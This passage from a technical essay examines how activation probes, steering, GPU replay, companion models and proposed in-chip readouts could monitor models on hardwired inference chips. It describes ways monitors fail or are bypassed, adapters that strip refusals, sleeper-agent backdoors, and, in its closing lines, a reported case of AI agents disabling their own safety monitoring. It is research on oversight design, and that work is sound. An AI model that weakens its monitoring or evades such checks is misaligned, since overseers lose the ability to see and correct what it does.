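A rank-one adapter shows what happens instead. Let B be the steering vector v, and let A be a single row a. The adapter then adds

(a·x)v

This has the right direction, but its strength is a·x and changes from token to token. How close it comes to a constant depends on how much the inputs have in common. Write x = μ + δ, where μ is the average input and δ is the part specific to this token. If the engineer sets a = αμ/‖μ‖², the strength is

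a·x = α(1 + μ·δ/‖μ‖²)

The first term is the intended steering strength, and the second is the error. If the error is typically 0.2, most tokens get between 80% and 120% of the intended steering. The adapter is a poor substitute if the average input is small compared with the differences between tokens.

The variation can also be useful. The number *a*·*x* is calculated the same way as a linear probe's score, so a rank-one adapter acts as a probe connected to a steering vector. An engineer could train *a* to give high values for dangerous requests, and the adapter would then push the model towards refusal mainly when needed. But the adapter has no threshold, so an input with a slightly positive score still gets a little steering, and one with a negative score is pushed away from refusal. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this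 by first checking whether the activations match a chosen condition and adding the refusal vector only if they do. A plain adapter can't do this because it has no comparison or switch.

A chip designer could make the copy exact by giving the adapter an extra input that always equals 1. The adapter could then multiply that input by αv and ignore the rest of x. This seems like a small change for a chip that already has adapter circuits, but Taalas has not indicated that the HC1 includes it.

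Adapters use more memory than steering vectors. A rank-16 adapter on every large matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million weights, or 84 MB at 16-bit precision. Taalas hasn't said how large an adapter the HC1 can hold, or whether it can use different adapters for different users at once.

### How well steering works

The loss of steering would matter more if steering were a dependable safety tool, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways to make two of Google's Gemma 2 models write about particular concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came second, and steering vectors did considerably worse. Simple methods based on averages were among the best at detecting concepts from activations.

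On the HC1, the operator therefore gives up more by losing read access than by losing write access. Prompting and fine-tuning, the two methods that beat steering, are both still available, because a prompt works on any chip and the HC1 supports LoRA adapters, a form of fine-tuning. But getting a model to mention a subject is different from stopping it from helping an attacker, who can argue against an instruction in the prompt but not against a steering vector.

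Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods of changing a model's internal computation on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. A vector that works on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on the model in the next chip.

The side effects occur because the next layer rescales the whole vector to a standard length after the engineer adds αv. A strong steering vector therefore shrinks the information the model needs to answer the question. Suppose h has a length of 10 and αv is perpendicular to it. If αv has a length of 5, rescaling shrinks everything the model had already computed by about 11%. If αv is as long as h, it shrinks by 29%.

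In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model resisted jailbreaks better but scored lower on benchmarks unrelated to refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that adding vectors in random directions made safety-trained models comply with some harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Steering for a harmless purpose can therefore weaken a model's safeguards, so an operator would have to repeat the safety tests for each new vector.

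In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested steering on models including Llama 3.1 8B, the model built into the HC1. They found directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Steering against a trait during inference reduced it, but strong steering also lowered the model's general ability. Adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards preserved more of that ability. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training shifted the model less towards it. This method suits a hardwired chip because the benefit ends up in the weights or the adapter, so the finished model needs no steering.

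Steering is better established as a research tool. In the rhyme experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the edit worked only about half the time, which was enough to show that Claude was using its plan but would be of little use in a safeguard. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test and found that it misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. Researchers can run such experiments on a GPU before the weights go to the factory, so they don't need write access to the production chip.

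### Repairing a flaw after fabrication

Suppose that a month after an HC1-style chip goes into service, someone finds a phrase that makes the model explain how to build a weapon. The operator can block the phrase or add a text monitor within hours, because neither involves the chip. It can also move the affected users to a GPU that runs the same model much more slowly. Training and testing an adapter that makes the model refuse such requests might take a few days, while making a new chip takes months.

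Adapters can change whether a model refuses. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes an adapter, trained for less than $200, that removed nearly all of the model's refusals. An operator can use an adapter to repair a hardwired model, but anyone who can load one can also remove the model's safeguards. The operator should therefore control who can load adapters as carefully as it would control the weights on a GPU.

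An adapter's rank limits what it can repair. If D is the difference between the weight matrix the operator wants and the one in silicon, the adapter has to reproduce D as the product BA. A single wrong number, however large the error, gives D a rank of one, as does an error confined to one row, so a rank-one adapter can correct either exactly. Errors scattered over hundreds of rows and columns can give D a rank in the hundreds, and an adapter of rank 16 would correct only the largest components of D.

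Retraining a model tends to produce the second kind of difference. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics. The changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical adapters, and the adapters learned less in most of their tests. An operator can probably use an adapter to change the tone or format of the HC1's answers, or how often it refuses to answer, but can't use one to turn its model into the next version of Llama.

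| Flaw | What an adapter can do | When a new chip is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a known type of harmful request | Train it to refuse | If refusals spread to harmless requests |
| A few weights are wrong | Correct them exactly | If the errors are too widespread |
| The model lacks knowledge or ability | Add a limited amount | For a substantially better model |
| The model has a hidden trigger | Suppress it, if someone knows the trigger | If nobody can be sure that it is gone |
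| The chip has no reading point | At most, add a probe to the output layer | For access to the other layers |

Hidden triggers are the hardest of these to repair with confidence, even on a GPU. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write unsafe code when the prompt gave a certain year. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the model to hide it better. A developer using GPUs can delete the weights and return to an earlier version, but on a hardwired chip the suspect weights stay in service underneath the adapter until someone removes the card.

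It is unclear how long the replacement would take. Bajic says Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. SiliconANGLE gives two months as the time to tape-out, when a company sends the finished design to the factory, so manufacturing would add more time. Either way, the developer first has to retrain and test the model, and the operator has to install the new cards afterwards.

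The short schedule also applies only to a change of model, because Taalas achieves it by changing only two of the chip's layers. A reading point or an addition point for steering needs new transistors and wiring, which probably means changing the layers that all of its models share. An operator who wants either on a hardwired chip would have to request it while Taalas is still designing that generation, before anyone knows which model the chip will hold.

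## Recomputing activations elsewhere: replay and companion models

An operator whose chip returns only text can still get activations without waiting for new hardware. If the operator has the model's weights, it can run the finished conversation through a second copy of the model on a GPU. This is called replay, and it recovers the internal state of the model that wrote the answer. Otherwise, the operator can run the text through a different model, called a companion, and probe that, but this doesn't recover the original model's internal state.

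### How replay works

In replay, all the tokens are already known, so the GPU copy can process the whole transcript as one long prompt, using only prefill. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the copy computes the same vectors as the original chip, apart from rounding. Prefill typically handles three to ten times as many tokens per second as decode, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025).

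The pass can stop at the layer the probe reads. For a probe like Google's, which reads a layer halfway through Gemini, this saves about half the computation. Anthropic's all-layer probe would need nearly the full pass.

Replay requires no change to the serving chip or its software. The operator only has to save the token IDs, including those for the standing instructions, the hidden reasoning and the markers between turns. The operator should run the copy on those exact tokens instead of generating a new response, because Khatri found that probes often give different verdicts when two runs produce different text.

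Replay also removes the problem of moving a probe between chips. If a company serves one model on four kinds of hardware but replays all the transcripts on the same GPU setup, the probe always receives activations from that setup, so one threshold works for all four.

### What replay costs

A dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, needs about two operations per parameter per token. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses this rule to estimate the cost of recomputation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it gives

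2 × 70 × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token

Suppose a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's nominal 16-bit peak. It can then replay

(4 × 10¹⁴) / (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2,900 tokens per second

If a service handles a million tokens a second, replaying 5% of them takes about 18 GPUs, or 9 if the probe reads the middle layer and the replay stops there. Replaying every token would take about 350 GPUs, or 175 if the replay stops at the middle layer.

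These figures assume that the million tokens include prompts. Cankaya cites usage data in which the average request had 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens. If the million included only answer tokens, the operator would have to replay ten times as many tokens and would need 180 GPUs instead of 18. An operator that already runs prefill on GPUs, as in Cerebras' combined service with AMD, could probe the prompt there, keep its KV cache and replay only the answer.

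The estimate also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which grows with the length of the conversation. Cankaya estimates that this work equals that of the feed-forward networks at a context of about three times the vector length, or roughly 25,000 tokens for vectors of 8,192 numbers. At 16-bit precision the weights take up 140 GB, so the operator has to split the copy across at least two 80 GB GPUs, and communication between them lowers the speed somewhat.

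*BoRP* (2026), which presents a system for rating the quality of user sessions, reports that discarding the middle of long dialogues cut prefill computation by about 64% without reducing agreement with human raters. This method is a poor fit for replay because removing tokens changes the activations of all later ones. An attacker could also put the harmful request in the discarded middle.

Replaying everything would cancel the energy savings of the most efficient chips. Under the same assumptions, an H100 GPU can replay 25,000 tokens a second from Llama 3.1 8B. One of Taalas's HC1 chips generates 17,000 tokens a second, so replaying its output would take about two-thirds of the GPU's time. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so replay would use around 480 watts on average, while the HC1 uses about 200.

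### Late verdicts and imperfect copies

The operator can replay the prompt while the chip is generating the answer. At 2,900 tokens a second, one GPU would take about 1.9 seconds to process a 5,400-token prompt, and several GPUs splitting the work would take less. Replay can check the answer's text only after the chip has generated it. As Khatri points out, a probe on the serving chip can sometimes flag an answer before the harmful tokens appear, but replay can protect the user from those tokens only if the operator holds them back.

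The replay method in *LLM-42* (2026) is designed to make a model's answers reproducible, but it could also support runtime oversight. The server generates tokens at full speed, replays them in fixed-size windows and releases them to the user only after the replay confirms them. If it finds a mismatch, it goes back and corrects the text. LLM-42 doesn't include a safety probe, but one could read the activations from each replayed window before the server releases the text.

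Replay can't steer the original answer, because the model has already written it. The operator can block a flagged answer or generate a new one on the GPU copy with steering, which loses the fast chip's speed for that conversation.

The copy also has to match the deployed model's weights, number formats and adapters. For the HC1, it needs the chip's exact weights and whatever adapter was active for the request. Without that adapter, the copy would compute the activations of a slightly different model.

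Whoever runs the replay must have the weights. OpenAI could presumably replay conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol served on Cerebras, but its customers could not. Replay would be much slower if developers adopted models that pass vectors instead of tokens between reasoning steps, because the copy would have to recompute those steps in order.

### Checking that the copy matches the chip

An operator can test the copy using only the chip's output. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, start from the fact that a server's random choice of token isn't truly random, because software generates the random numbers from a seed. In a common method, the server adds a random number gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to each candidate token's score ℓᵢ and picks the highest total:

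zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

A verifier with the same seed can reproduce the random numbers. It replays the transcript, finds the token a that its own copy would have picked and compares it with the token b that the chip picked:

error = z_a − z_b

The error is zero when the tokens agree. If the copy gives two candidates totals of 12.31 and 12.30, rounding on the chip could reverse their order, but the error would be only 0.01. A large error means the chip picked a token with a clearly lower total in the copy. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in correct setups, but the match rate was often above 95% in slightly faulty ones too, so the verifier has to average the error over many tokens.

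The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a faulty batch scores higher than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | AUC, 100 tokens | AUC, 1,000 tokens | AUC, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache reduced to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
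| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The method can therefore confirm that a setup is right, but a short conversation may not contain enough tokens to reveal a small mismatch. Correct software can also look faulty. For the same model, a different but valid inference program produced an average error of 0.06, more than the 0.05 produced by 4-bit weights, so an operator would need to measure the normal error for its own combination of chip and GPU before setting a threshold.

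Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on specialized chips. In November 2025 they sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature set to zero so that the seed didn't matter, then replayed about 500,000 output tokens per service. Groq's error fell between those of the 16-bit reference and a version with an 8-bit KV cache, so a GPU copy can closely match the output of a model running on a very different chip. Cerebras' output diverged more, probably in large part because the service used an older chat template and system prompt. An operator that records the exact input tokens would avoid that mismatch.

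A more sensitive version compares activations. The provider multiplies each activation by a random matrix that reduces it to a few numbers, and the verifier does the same with its own copy. The distance between the two results revealed the use of 4-bit weights after two tokens. But this doesn't work with a chip that returns only text, because the provider needs access to the chip's activations.

Cankaya shows that recomputed activations can sometimes be matched exactly rather than approximately. On Nvidia GPUs, repeated runs gave bit-identical results when they used the same GPU model, weights, number format, split of the model across GPUs, software versions and batch size at each step. Some models with integer weights were exceptions. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. In one attention block with 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate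 values exactly. Nobody appears to have published such a program for Groq, Cerebras or Taalas chips.

Checking every conversation this way is unnecessary if the aim is to catch a provider that misreports some of its work. If a share p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one in k random checks is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya estimates the computation at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The GPU in the earlier example would take less than three hours to do this.

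Cryptographic proofs would let a provider show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing its inputs, but they are far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass through Llama 2 13B, after 986 seconds of preparation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) presents a method that proves only a sample of the computation, so errors in the unchecked parts could go undetected.

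Rinberg and colleagues propose a replay server to catch an attacker who has taken over an inference server and is stealing the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. They estimate that it would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A company that runs a replay server for security could also run a probe on it with almost no extra computation, because the replay already produces the activations.

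### Rakuten's companion model

A company without the main model's weights can probe a companion that reads the same text. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses one to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how it works:

1. The software splits a message into pieces of up to 128 tokens and runs them through Llama 3.1 8B, which operates alongside the model that answers the user.
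2. A sparse autoencoder converts the residual stream after layer 12 into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once.
3. A classifier uses these features to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of them.

Rakuten can then remove the personal data before processing the message further. The teams trained the classifier entirely on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' data, and tested it on real messages in English and Japanese. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features generalized much better from synthetic to real messages than those that used raw activations.

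The best probe achieved an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall R, the share of personal data that the system finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When Goodfire instead prompted the same Llama model to find and write out the personal data, it scored 51%. The small model's activations therefore contained a lot of information that was missing from its answers.

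A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, found as many items as the probe when the boundaries had to match exactly and more when partial matches counted, so activations aren't necessarily better than text for this task. Goodfire compared the probe's cost with that of large general-purpose models of similar accuracy. The probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. The probe's advantage over DeBERTa is that Rakuten can add a probe for another kind of content without retraining the companion or running another model.

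### What a companion can't show

Personal data is visible in the text, so it hardly matters which model's activations the probe reads. The choice matters more when the evidence is something the main model has computed but not written. For example, the main model might insert a subtle flaw in a program and describe the program as safe. If the companion model doesn't detect the flaw, a probe on its activations can't detect it either.

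*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on models' activations for signs of sabotage and deception. The probes beat every monitor that saw only the models' actions, and they worked in tests about a model's internal state that were designed so that outside monitors couldn't pass. They could be only as accurate as the model's beliefs, so they wouldn't catch an honest mistake.

Some problems that seem internal to a model leave traces in its text that probes on another model can detect. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. Probes trained on one model also detected them in text from other models.

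*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a method for transferring a probe to another model by comparing activations with those from a set of reference examples. An operator could use it to avoid training new probes for each replayed model. The method still needs activations from the model being monitored, so it doesn't make a companion model more informative about that model.

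For harmful content that is visible in the answer, a text monitor may be the better choice. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes on Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter text monitor. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote the answers itself, a rolling-average probe had an AUC of 0.971 and Qwen3Guard had 0.996. When Qwen2.5-32B acted as a companion, reading answers from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the probe's AUC was 0.887 and Qwen3Guard's was 0.916. Because both scores fell, those answers were probably harder to classify, and the probe's drop can't be attributed to the companion setup alone.

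The difference in computation is much clearer. When the activations were already available, Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much computation as the probe. But recomputing them with a separate pass through the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 28 trillion operations for a conversation of 442 tokens, the average in the study. That is eight times as many as Qwen3Guard needs. Replay also requires a separate pass, so it is worth running mainly for problems that the text doesn't reveal.

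A companion model can still be a good safeguard. Guan and colleagues used their probe to block answers from a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training during later fine-tuning. The jailbreak success rate fell from 50% to 4.2%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The attackers didn't adapt to the probe, so the result may overstate the protection.

### Four arrangements compared

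The table assumes a main model with 70 billion parameters. The companion model is Rakuten's, stopped at layer 12, and the text monitor has 4 billion parameters.

| Arrangement | Earliest verdict on the answer | Extra operations per token | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the serving chip | Before the next token | About 1 million | The model's own state, including things it doesn't write |
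| Replay on a GPU | After the copy has read the text | 140 billion, or 70 billion to the middle layer | The same, if the copy matches |
| Probe on a companion | After the companion has read the text | About 5 billion | What another model recognizes in the text |
| Text monitor | After the monitor has read the text and done any reasoning | 8 billion, plus any reasoning | What is visible in the text, with an explanation if the operator asks for one |

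The on-chip figure is for a linear probe that reads every layer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a probe of this size added 0.69 milliseconds on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe read the last prompt token to predict whether the model needed a tool. The other arrangements also need memory for a second model. In tests reported in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a small model with a built-in probe used at most 7 GB of GPU memory, while adding a separate monitor raised the total to between 8 and 22.8 GB.

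An operator whose chip outputs only text could run a companion model on all traffic and replay only the most suspicious 5% to the middle layer. At a million tokens a second, the companion would take about 13 GPUs and the replay another 9, for a total of 22, compared with 175 to replay everything to that layer.

The companion selects what to replay from the text alone, so it would miss a deceptive answer that looks harmless. As with activation logs, the operator should therefore also replay a small random sample of conversations, which could reveal a recurring problem in the model itself. If the model concealed something in one conversation in a thousand, a 1% sample of a million conversations would include about ten such cases for the probe to examine.

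## Proposals for monitoring built into the chip

Replay and companion models work around a chip that returns only text. A more direct approach is to build the monitoring into the chip. Most published proposals come from researchers who want governments to be able to check how companies and other countries use AI hardware. Their designs therefore measure the amount and type of computation, the software and weights a chip runs, or the traffic between chips. Only a few proposals would read a model's activations, and nobody appears to have built such a monitor for a large language model.

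### Counting computation

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several features that designers could add to AI chips. A chip could report its location, how much computation it had done and which other chips it had worked with. With offline licensing, it would run only while it held a valid licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a list of the operations a chip may perform, and inspections that compare snapshots of its memory with the work its owner declared.

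These measurements could expose someone secretly training a large model, but they reveal almost nothing about the content of a conversation. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion operations per token whether the user asks for a recipe or malware. The operation count wouldn't confirm that a probe was running either, since a linear probe on every layer changes it by less than 0.002%.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a broader design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It combines a small processor that outsiders can audit with an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. The processor would check the owner's claims using the AI chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters or power draw. An existing prototype measures power draw, which can help distinguish types of workload but contains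 no usable information about what a model's activations represent. Memory and network traffic are more promising for probes because activations pass through both.

### Proving which software ran

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how an enclave proves what it is running, a procedure called attestation:

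1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software it loads.
3. The chip signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. A user or auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program.

Gloria Z suggests that a company could use attestation to show that every prompt passes through a safety classifier, without letting the auditor see any prompts. The same approach should work for a probe that runs inside an enclave and outputs only its score. An enclave lets an outsider confirm that the operator is using its access to activations, but it doesn't expand that access.

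The hash has to cover the probe's weights and alarm threshold as well as its code. Otherwise the operator could load a probe with all-zero weights, and the program would still match the published version. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this kind of omission. An attestation also covers only one deployment, so the operator could run the model without a probe in a second enclave on the same machine.

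*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates for individual outputs. The chip would sign a statement that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular input. This would help with replay, because whoever ran the second copy would know it had the same weights and tokens as the original.

Weights are easier to check when they are fixed in the chip. Gloria Z calls such chips theoretically possible but too inflexible for the industry, although Taalas has built one, the HC1, for a small model. An auditor who has identified an HC1 knows which base weights it uses and has to check only the adapter, but this doesn't give the auditor access to the model's activations.

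### Traffic between chips

Baker and colleagues also propose network taps, external devices that log a random sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts would later compare the sample with the work the owner declared. The comparison might catch a secret project that runs for weeks, but the sample would miss most tokens of any single harmful answer.

Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through. They suggest building it into the network interface controller, the device that connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. Current controllers handle up to 100 GB per second, and the data centre's owner can sometimes replace them with another company's model.

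If a large model spans several servers, its residual stream crosses these links, so an interlock could multiply each vector by a probe's weights as it passes. The number of layers the interlock could read would depend on how the engineers divided the model. If each of four servers held one group of layers, the interlock would receive three vectors per token. If the whole model fits in one server, the residual stream never reaches the controller. Anthropic's probes worked best when they read every layer, so an interlock would probably support only a weaker probe.

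### Separate processors that read a model's state

Guillotine, a system for containing dangerous AI models, is the design closest to what a probe needs (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025). It divides a machine's processor cores into two groups. Model cores run the AI, and hypervisor cores supervise it using memory that isn't wired to the model cores. Over a private connection, a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read or change its registers and memory, and let it continue. The hypervisor core could therefore run a probe or apply a steering vector without relying on software that the model might be able to alter.

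Guillotine also has six levels of isolation, the most extreme of which destroys the hardware. At the third, "severed", the model loses all contact with the outside world but its cores stay powered, so investigators can examine the memory. Five of seven administrators must agree to loosen the restrictions, but three are enough to tighten them.

The design would be hard to apply to today's language models, because its model cores resemble ordinary CPUs. GPUs, which do most of the computation in inference, are external devices that the model reaches through a monitored channel. If a GPU runs all the layers without returning to the CPU, that channel carries only the prompt and the new tokens. Returning to the CPU after every layer would expose the activations but lose much of the GPU's speed.

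Even if a designer put supervising cores inside the AI chip, pausing the chip to read its values would take time. If each pause lasted one microsecond and the monitor paused at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it would add 32 microseconds per token. That is about 0.5% of the 7 milliseconds the GPU took per token, but more than half of the 59 microseconds the HC1 takes. A fast chip therefore needs a monitor that reads values as they pass, without pausing the computation.

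Nvidia's GPUs may already contain a processor suitable for monitoring. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each GPU has 10 to 40 small management cores, some of which form a system processor with access to everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. Nvidia could in principle add monitoring to this processor by updating its firmware, the low-level software built into the device. The GPU accepts new firmware only if Nvidia has signed it. Nobody appears to have tested whether such small cores are fast enough to monitor a model as it runs.

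A separate device might also read activations from the GPU's HBM, since Nvidia supports direct memory access by other companies' hardware. It could read the KV cache there, but the residual stream would often be gone before the device could read it, unless the serving software left copies in a buffer, as DMI-Lib does.

Before large language models became common, hardware researchers had designed circuits to catch adversarial inputs, which contain small changes meant to fool a neural network. *Ptolemy* (2020) extends existing accelerators to follow the paths an input activates inside the network. In *DetectX* (2021), circuits measure the total current in analog arrays, which do arithmetic by adding currents. At first, the currents for normal and adversarial inputs overlapped too much for reliable detection. *RobustEdge* (2023) describes a detector of about 12 kB whose weights the accelerator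 loads once and reuses for many inputs. This detector examines the input rather than another model's activations, but it shows how a chip could have a fixed detection circuit with replaceable weights.

### A minimal activation readout

The following illustrative sketch, which is not a published design, shows roughly what a chip like the HC1 would need to run one linear probe across all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer contributes its own partial score, as in Anthropic's all-layer probe, so the circuit does not have to gather the activation vectors from every layer in one place.

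| Part | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Reading points | Copy the residual stream after each layer | 32 points, 4,096 numbers each |
| Loadable weights | Hold the probe in SRAM | 131,072 numbers, or 262 kB at 16 bits |
| Accumulator | Add the products from all layers | One 32-bit number for each token in progress |
| Output channel | Send the score to the host computer | 4 bytes per token, or 68 kB per second |

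The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per weight:

2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 operations per token

The model needs about 16 billion, so the probe's share is

262,144 / (16 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.0016%

Monitoring should also use little energy. At 5 picojoules per operation, the arithmetic would take 1.3 microjoules per token, or about 0.01% of the HC1's 12 millijoules. If moving the vectors and reading the weights raised this tenfold, it would still be only 0.1%. Only the chip's designer could work out the overhead of the wiring, because it depends on how far each reading point is from the circuit that uses the reading.

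One multiplier per layer might be fast enough. At a billion multiplications a second, it would finish a 4,096-number vector in 4.1 microseconds, well before that layer received the same user's next token. If the chip kept all its layers busy at once with different users' tokens, a new vector could arrive at each layer every 1.8 microseconds, and three multipliers per layer would be enough.

The host computer can do the rest in software. It can average the scores over several tokens, keep the highest one, and compare the result with a threshold. Engineers could then change those steps at any time.

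A circuit this simple would limit operators to linear probes, but the loss may be small. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares probes that detect harmful prompts. A linear probe with 5,377 parameters had an F1 score of 86.9%, and a small neural network with 1.38 million had 88.2%. Google's linear probe did much worse on long prompts. Its averaging step caused much of that failure, but the host could replace that step in this design.

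To support neural-network probes as well, a designer could provide 100 sets of weights that engineers could assign to any one layer. The weights would take up 819 kB, and the host could run the rest of the probe on the 100 results. The output would increase from 4 bytes to 400 bytes per token, which is still tiny compared with the full activations.

The readout wouldn't allow steering, which would still need its own addition point at each layer.

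### Confidentiality and access

Security engineers have good reason to close the ports that expose a chip's internal values. Li and colleagues recovered much of a user's text from activations alone. A competitor might also use a large collection of activations to train a copy of the model, although nobody appears to have measured how much this data would help.

Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's confidential computing mode, a secure enclave for GPUs, already blocks the direct memory reads that an outside monitor would use. Encryption would block other routes too, since a monitor on the network can't read an encrypted residual stream unless it has the key or sits inside the protected area.

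Putting the probe where the activations are and letting only its score leave the chip would reconcile the two. The score carries far less information than the residual stream, and the chip could reduce it further by rounding the score to eight levels (3 bits) or reporting only one verdict per conversation. This protection takes little computation compared with encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its HBM would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's total, although dedicated circuits could reduce this.

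Scores can still be harmful, however, because whoever chooses the probe's weights also chooses what the score reveals. A probe for medical or political topics would expose users even if it output only one bit. Loadable weights could also turn the readout into a slow debugging port. If someone set one weight to 1 and the rest to 0, the unrounded score would be exactly one number from the residual stream, apart from a known constant. By running the same 1,000-token text 4,096 times with a different weight set to 1 each time, they could recover every vector from one layer. At 17,000 tokens per second, this would take about four minutes for one layer and about two hours for all 32.

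The chip should therefore accept only weights with a valid digital signature, and limit how often anyone can replace them. For their own design, Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring several parties to approve each update. For a probe, a developer and an outside auditor could both have to approve, so that neither could change what it detects alone. The operator should also hide the probe's scores from users, because an attacker who could see them would know which changes to a prompt made it look safer.

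### Chip schedules and probe updates

Designing a chip takes much longer than training a probe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new features to all leading AI chips would take one to four years once manufacturers began work. Newer chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If work began at the end of 2026, chips with the new features would displace the old ones between 2030 and 2034.

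OpenAI designed Jalapeño in nine months, which shows how much a company can shorten the first stage. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company was still making major changes on the day it froze the design. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from the first hires and get about 16 months. They also report that OpenAI has scheduled most production for the end of 2027, more than three years after the work began. A second version was in the factory by August 2026, so a company that misses the first tape-out may get another chance within a year.

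Probes can go out of date within months as attackers adapt. Loading new weights onto the chip solves this problem as long as the new probe uses the same kind of arithmetic at the same reading points. It doesn't help if researchers discover that the best evidence lies inside attention or in individual neurons. A designer can hedge by including more reading points than anyone currently needs, but can't anticipate every future tool.

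Manufacturers also usually can't repair a security flaw in the circuits of chips they have already sold, as Baker and colleagues point out. They calculate, as an example, that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A flaw in the readout would rarely justify that expense, so the operator would probably keep using the chips and go back to monitoring text.

### What hardware adds to software probes

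On a programmable chip, software can already do most of what the readout would do. In Khatri's Undercurrent, engineers edit a configuration file to choose which layers and token positions to read and which probe to use. With Zhang and colleagues' GPU probes running, vLLM kept about 99% of its normal throughput on larger models. A hardware readout would therefore save little computation on these chips.

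Fast intervention does not require a monitor built into the chip either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent's action may finish before the company's asynchronous monitor flags it. An operator can avoid this in software by running the check inline and holding the action until the check finishes.

The better argument for building monitoring into the chip is that it is harder to switch off. Anyone who can edit the serving software can remove a software probe. That may include an AI agent with access to the code, though the agent can't delete a circuit. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

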